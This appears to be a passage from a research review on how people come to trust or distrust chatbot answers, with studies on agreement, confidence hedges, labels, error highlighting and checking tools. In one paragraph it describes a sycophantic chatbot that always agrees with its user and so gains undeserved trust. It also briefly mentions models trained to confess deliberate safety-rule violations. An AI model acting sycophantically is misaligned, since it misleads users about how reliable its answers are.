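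Participants learned to tell more accurate advisors from less accurate ones with or without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people do this without feedback by using their own confidence instead. If you are certain of your answer, anyone who disagrees is probably wrong, so you can trust them less in future. You learn little from a disagreement when you are guessing.

The method works only for people who know something about the subject. If a person is right with probability a, an advisor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on two-option questions

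agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate advisor on 66% of questions and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%. This 12-point gap is smaller than the 30-point gap in accuracy, but it is noticeable over many questions. A person who is only guessing will agree with both advisors half the time, so they can't learn anything about the advisors' accuracy from agreement.

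This may explain why Jones and colleagues got a different result. They arranged the first four conversations so that each student had initially been wrong about half the questions and the advisor agreed with the student on half, which made agreement equal for good and bad advisors. Everyday use probably falls between the two designs. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, but most also ask some questions they can partly answer themselves, and those could help them judge the rest.

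Judging an advisor by how often it agrees with you is misleading when it shares your mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people without feedback then misjudge advisors in predictable ways. A sycophantic chatbot would be an extreme case. If a user is right 70% of the time and the chatbot always agrees, the chatbot is also right 70% of the time. An independent chatbot that is right 90% of the time would agree with the same user on only 66% of questions. A user who judged by agreement would come to trust the worse chatbot more. Trust could therefore rise through unnoticed errors, but this is only a prediction for chatbots, because the experiment used human-sounding advisors and a task involving dots.

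People can also use shortcuts other than agreement. *The Belief Update Gate* cites Lu and Yin, who found that people with little feedback on an AI's performance use rules of thumb that can lead them to rely on it too much or too little.

### Longer series of AI advice

In the experiment by Peters and Scharlau, people received made-up AI advice while classifying nine blocks of 24 images. They apparently weren't told after each image whether they were right. The advice's accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, 60% and 45% over the middle three blocks, then recovered. Participants rated their trust five times during the experiment.

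The paper contradicts itself about whether trust rose or fell. According to the results and discussion, trust fell during the period of bad advice and did not recover, and Peters says the same in *AI study shows*, a Paderborn University press release. But according to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell. The regression coefficients also indicate a rise if they are based on the weights printed in the paper. A fall is more likely, because the discussion explains it at length and Peters repeats it. A rise would be striking evidence that trust can grow while errors go unnoticed, but citing the paper for that would require checking the published data first.

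If trust did fall, people noticed the decline without feedback because they had some skill at the task. Their average sensitivity without AI was 0.95, which means someone with no bias would be right about 68% of the time. With advice, they accepted 86% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones.

Peters and Scharlau found no substantial change in trust after the first drop in accuracy, from 90% to 75%, possibly because the drop had little effect on how often people and the AI disagreed. By the agreement formula, it would lower agreement from about 65% to 59% for a person who is right 68% of the time, adding only one or two disagreements in a block of 24 images. At 45% accuracy, agreement would be about 48%, or four more disagreements per block than at the start. An AI's accuracy could therefore fall enough to matter to its users before they had much chance of noticing.

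Half the participants read instructions to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, but they improved slightly less with its advice than participants who read neutral instructions. The warning may have made them reject a few more right answers while doing little to stop them from accepting wrong ones. They read it only once, before starting, and a reminder beside each answer might work better.

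Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) found the clearest rise in trust. In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, they had people estimate jail sentences for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. When the AI was highly accurate, trust rose over the series and reliance did not decline. A second study gave similar results. In the learning model's terms, participants' trust began below the success rate they observed. Because the AI was accurate, this is weak evidence that trust would also rise with an inaccurate AI whose errors people missed.

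Kahr and colleagues also found that trust and reliance influenced each other from one case to the next. People who had trusted the advice more in earlier cases relied on it more later, and greater earlier reliance was also followed by greater trust. This fits Lee and See's loop between trust and monitoring, though the experiment didn't measure how closely people checked the advice.

The same experiment is one of the few to vary presentation over repeated use, with some participants getting human-like explanations and others abstract ones. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the AI was highly accurate, which suggests that they did not make people accept answers regardless of the AI's accuracy. They may still have made people more willing to accept the accurate AI's occasional mistakes.

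### What happens after people notice errors?

Trust can fall quickly when people notice errors, and it can take a long time to recover. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisors' reputations form fast and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested trust recovery with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned whether the AI was right. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For most questions, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide to whether it was right.

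One group saw ten such answers, then five that were wrong despite high stated confidence, and then 45 more normal ones. After the five errors, its members bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal answers. They also judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89% in the other group. Five answers that were right despite low stated confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

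Other groups saw between one and nine confident errors. The table shows the estimated immediate change in bets and the average bet over the last 20 questions.

| Confident errors in a row | Change in bets | Average bet, last 20 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | −0.5 cents | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 7 | −1.2 cents | 5.5 cents |
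| 9 | −0.9 cents | 5.8 cents |

The drop after a single error could easily be due to chance (p = .24). More than five errors did not lower bets any further than five did. Bets recovered slowly in every group that saw three or more errors. After more than 20 normal answers, people in these groups were still betting about a cent less than the first group.

Bets are an imperfect measure of trust in this game. Participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a small bet shows doubt about their own judgment of whether it was right. Five confident errors gave them good reason to doubt the AI's stated confidence, which was the only evidence they had when betting. Their slow recovery is harder to justify, since they saw that the stated confidence had become useful again.

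People also react to how serious an error is. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch an AI label 14 images as harmful or harmless. Some participants imagined they were military operators, and others imagined they were moderating social media for children. In most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image at the start, at the end or at a random point. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image.

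Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when the AI made a severe mistake at the end. It averaged 3.35 when that mistake was mild, although the AI was right on 13 of 14 images in both cases. As one participant put it, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military scenario, trust was about 0.8 points lower after a severe mistake at the end than after no mistakes. None of the differences in the social media scenario were significant, but with only about 23 people per group, the experiment could have missed fairly large ones.

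The evidence that timing matters is weaker than the evidence for severity. Average trust was 3.01 after a mistake at the end and 3.11 after one at the start, and the paper doesn't list a significant difference between severe mistakes at the end and severe mistakes at the start. The learning model predicts some effect of timing, because later answers reduce the effect of an early error. If each answer moves trust a tenth of the way toward the level that answer supports, an error on the last of 14 answers should lower final trust about four times as much as an error on the first. But the model treats all errors alike, so it can't explain why a severe error lowers trust more.

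When most errors go unnoticed, a strong reaction to a noticed error can bring trust closer to the chatbot's true accuracy, even though the reaction may look excessive. A user who notices a quarter of a chatbot's errors misses three for every one they catch. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and a noticed error moves trust five times as far, proportionally, as an apparent success. Trust then settles at about 79%, rather than the 95% it would reach if both had equal weight. This correction requires the user to notice some errors. If they notice none and never mistake a correct answer for an error, trust drifts toward 100% whatever the chatbot's accuracy.

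## Which ways of presenting answers help people tell right from wrong?

People get better at telling right answers from wrong ones when an answer gives them specific details to check, or when warnings appear mainly on wrong answers. Both are hard to do because users often lack the knowledge to check the details, and a language model's confidence is only a moderately good guide to which of its answers are wrong. Warnings that appear regardless of whether an answer is wrong tend to make people reject right answers too.

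A change in presentation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones if it reduces their acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. Lowering trust in general doesn't do this. For example, Peters and Scharlau's instruction to stay cautious left people slightly worse at using AI advice. Showing people arguments for and against an answer may help, but the experiment by Palod and colleagues was too small to confirm it.

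A change in presentation can reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones and still do more harm than good, because right answers usually outnumber wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and rejecting a right answer is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, the change is worthwhile only if acceptance of wrong answers falls by more than four times as many percentage points as acceptance of right ones.

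### Hedges on wrong answers only

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* has the best test of well-placed hedges. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, picks one and places it out of the person's sight. The 210 participants, all in the UK, took the describer's role and said after each move whether they would accept it, undo it or ask the AI for more information. The AI had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

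Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ (recalculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
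| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

The descriptions lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and barely lowered acceptance of right ones. The AI's original messages often repeated the person's vague wording, so they sounded the same whether the move was right or wrong. A precise description let participants compare the piece with the instruction. They thought the AI sounded equally confident with and without descriptions, so the improvement didn't come from tone. The improvement depended on having something to compare the description with, which the newsletter writer lacked.

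In the third version, the researchers, who knew the correct pieces, added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which could easily be chance. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge also fell, from 51% to 37%, so seeing a few hedges may have made people more careful in general, as first-person hedges seemed to do in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues.

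Even these ideal hedges would help less if the AI were more accurate. In the puzzle, adding them to the descriptions prevented about 13 wrong acceptances per 100 moves and led people to reject about 2 more right moves. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 80% of the time, the hedges would prevent about 4 wrong acceptances per 100 moves and lead people to reject about 4 more right moves. They might reject fewer right moves than that, since such an AI would give them fewer hedges to react to.

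No chatbot can place hedges this way, because doing so requires knowing which answers are wrong. The fourth version used a method that a developer could deploy. The researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever the probabilities were spread widely enough across the pieces. About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges were little better than hedges placed at random.

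People nevertheless took the hedges seriously. They accepted 41% of wrong moves with a hedge and 62% without one, and 49% of right moves with a hedge and 72% without. Acceptance was a little over 20 points lower for hedged moves, whether they were right or wrong. Compared with descriptions alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by 7. Neither the changes in acceptance nor the decline in people's ability to tell right moves from wrong ones was statistically significant, but the results show no sign of a benefit.

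Participants judged recordings, so they only said what they would do. In a live game, someone who saw the AI hedge could ask which piece it meant, and perhaps accept a correct move they would otherwise have rejected.

### Why a model's confidence misses many errors

A model may be able to estimate roughly how often it is wrong (calibration) without being able to identify which answers are wrong (discrimination). *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) draws this distinction, which also applies to users.

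Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% sure of the other 50, of which 30 are right. Its confidence levels are perfectly calibrated and correctly predict 25 errors in total. But if it hedges on every answer in the less certain group, it hedges on 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which can't be told apart by confidence because the model is 60% sure of them all. It also states the remaining 5 errors with confidence.

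The AUC of this model's confidence is 70%, where 50% is chance. In the research that Yona and colleagues reviewed, the AUC was usually between 70% and 85% for factual questions. They also simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and declines to answer when it is unsure. To reduce errors to 5% of the answers it gives, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers if its AUC were 71%, and about 28% if its AUC were 85%. The loss becomes negligible only at an AUC of about 95%.

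Many of the reviewed figures come from older models such as GPT-4, and newer models may do better. On the puzzle task, though, the AUC was only 55% to 66% for three models, including GPT-5.5. Part of the reason is that the models could be wrong without being uncertain. Vaguer instructions raised both errors and uncertainty. Adding look-alike pieces raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely changed uncertainty, because the model often assigned high confidence to one of the look-alikes.

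Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never completely separate their right answers from their wrong ones. As evidence, they cite work in which researchers trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but the training didn't carry over to factual errors. This result fits the idea that a model can't report an error it has no internal signal of, but it doesn't show how much those signals could improve.

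They recommend that models hedge on doubtful answers instead of withholding them. A hedge would mean that the model might well give a different answer if asked again, which a model can in principle report accurately. Users would then still see the 30 right answers in the example, but a user who rejects every hedged answer would discard those 30 just as the model would have withheld them. The proposal works much better for someone who can check answers. By looking up only the 50 hedged ones, that person could catch 20 of the 25 errors for half the effort.

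Hedges based on a model's confidence are most likely to help when that confidence is a better guide than the user's own judgment. This was the case in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where matching the wording to the model's confidence seemed to help. In the puzzle experiment, the hedges were a worse guide than participants' own judgment. On the moves that participants judged, the model's uncertainty had an AUC of 50%, which is no better than chance, while participants who saw descriptions achieved the equivalent of about 67%.

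### Confidence labels

Developers can also show confidence outside the text of the answer, as a label or a percentage. Warren and colleagues tested this with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. One wrong answer recommended watering the snake plant every day.

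Some participants saw no indicator, and some saw only source icons. Others saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so half the labels were misleading.

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, right answers got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.62. The indication was meaningless, but it affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those shown with low confidence 3.62.

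The label's effect didn't differ detectably between right and wrong answers. If the effects of the label and of correctness simply add up, a wrong answer labeled high-confidence and a right answer labeled low-confidence would both be rated about 3.7. Labels that were always correct would double the gap between right and wrong answers to about 0.3 points, or a third of a standard deviation, which is a small improvement for a perfect signal.

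Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Their trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if it was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. The larger fall may be reasonable, because most people already thought the answer was fairly accurate and so learned more from finding out it was wrong. After this feedback, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, which fits the large effects of feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

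Warren and colleagues found that trust fell further when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence label, and they suggest that designers err on the side of caution. But the extra drop was small, and trust had further to fall because the high-confidence labels had made people's first impressions more favorable. People also rated just one screenshot and had nothing to decide, so the study can't show whether a misleading label leads anyone to act on a wrong answer.

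Confidence labels meant to guide checking could also reduce it. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people understood confidence in several ways, including as the chance that the answer was right and as how much of it came from a source. One user thought high confidence meant that "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

### Highlighting errors or hiding them

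A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so readers learn little about any one statement from a single label on the whole answer. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared ways of treating the false statements. The 148 participants, all employees of one company, imagined they were journalists and read four short biographies by ChatGPT. About 43% of the factual claims in the original texts were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, using only the text and a linked Wikipedia page.

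| Version of the biography | Judged correctly | Opened the link | Trust (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False statements highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True statements highlighted in blue | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False statements removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False statements made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

Hiding the false statements raised stated trust compared with each of the other three versions. The evidence on behavior is weaker. People judged significantly more statements correctly when the errors were hidden than when they were highlighted, but not significantly more than with the original text. Do and Geyer nevertheless conclude that hiding errors calibrates trust better than leaving the text alone. They may well be right, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gain from vague wording runs from 1 to 23 points,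 though this isn't corrected for the number of comparisons.

The highlighting result is surprising because the orange marked exactly the false statements. Well-placed hedges helped people in the puzzle experiment, but this equally accurate cue seems to have had no effect or made things worse. Some people may have read the highlights as emphasis. People also opened the Wikipedia link less often, perhaps because they thought the software had done the checking for them, but neither difference from the original text was significant.

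Hiding errors improves the answer itself more than people's ability to judge it. Once the false statements were gone, participants could do well by accepting whatever the text supported and rejecting the rest. Higher trust was also appropriate, since the texts went from 57% to 100% true.

That depended on human fact-checkers, who had labeled every statement in advance. A chatbot would have to rely on something like its own confidence, and Yona and colleagues cite an AUC of only 68% to 72% for GPT-4o mini on biographies. Software that hid statements on that basis would remove many true ones and leave some false ones. Readers might not notice either problem. They rated the shortened biographies about as complete as the originals, probably because they had never heard of the people described.

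### Tools for checking long answers

Two experimental tools help people inspect an answer without changing its text. The first, described in *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), marks specific doubtful points and ranks them, explaining what might be wrong with each and suggesting how to check it. The researchers compared it with a simpler display that labeled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Each of the 18 participants used both, and could make up to five checks on each text before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

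With U-Lens, people used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements that had no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the work less mentally demanding. These results are consistent with the evidence that models are poor at recognizing their own errors, because U-Lens only had to find some of the errors and the researchers had chosen texts that were neither nearly flawless nor full of mistakes.

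After finding a statement to check, people still have to judge whether it's right. Participants correctly judged 72.5% of the statements they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but the difference wasn't significant. Nearly every statement they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so they would have been right about 97% of the time by calling all of them wrong. Because they checked so few correct statements with U-Lens, the experiment can't show whether people accepted more or fewer correct statements with it.

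Readers may also save time by checking the unmarked text less carefully. Six participants worried that the marks broke up their reading or gave them a poorer sense of the whole. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues rated the notes that participants wrote for their teammate and found that they improved, but they don't report how many errors remained in the text. Spending 22 minutes on one answer might suit a report for work, but few people would do it for a question about a telescope.

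The second tool changed how much trust people reported but not how they behaved. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches them with claims in scientific papers. The interface shows which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out. In the experiment, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written texts about four papers on Mars exploration, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary links to the sources.

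Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with ordinary links (an average of 3.68 versus 4.22 out of 7), but they edited its text about as much. The similarity between the AI's text and their final version was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without, where 1 means no edits. They found PaperTrail harder to use. The researchers had asked them to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

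The amount of editing is a crude measure of reliance. Deleting a true sentence counts the same as deleting a false one, and correcting a wrong number counts as almost no editing. PaperTrail could have helped people make better edits without making them edit more, and the experiment would not have detected it. The experiment does show that a tool can make experts more doubtful without making them rewrite more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure need checking to be easy, not merely possible. U-Lens gives this some support because it told people where to start, but its users also had a fixed number of checks that they had to use.

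### Teaching people where a model fails

People could also learn in advance which kinds of question a model gets wrong. A lesson might be "do not use the chatbot for linear equations in one variable". In earlier work, such lessons hadn't made people more accurate when they answered exam questions with a language model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

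They describe a group of questions by two numbers:

coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all of the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A lesson is most useful when its coverage and error ratio are both high. With low coverage it prevents few errors, and with a low error ratio it warns people away from answers that are usually right. The researchers looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. On a set of school math problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors.

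So there were patterns to teach, but finding them automatically was harder. The clustering method from the earlier work didn't reliably recover the known patterns, so its users may have learned inaccurate lessons. A simpler method, which showed a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, came closer to recovering them.

Stringham and colleagues also argue that the earlier work measured the wrong thing. Someone may learn that a chatbot is bad at a certain kind of problem but still be unable to solve the problem alone, so their final answer is no more accurate. In a new user study, the researchers asked people to predict whether the model would get each question right. Teaching improved these predictions but again didn't raise the accuracy of people working with the model. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar gap between people's ability to judge an answer and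 their ability to improve on it. Being able to predict when a model will be wrong is still useful outside an experiment, where people can look elsewhere or ask someone who knows.

Following such a lesson strictly can mean rejecting many right answers. In a group with an error ratio of 0.5, a user who rejects every answer gives up two right answers for each wrong one avoided. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. Rejecting the whole group also does nothing about errors outside it, which for GPT-4o on the math problems were 89% of all errors. As models improve and their remaining errors scatter across many kinds of question, there may be fewer simple lessons to teach.
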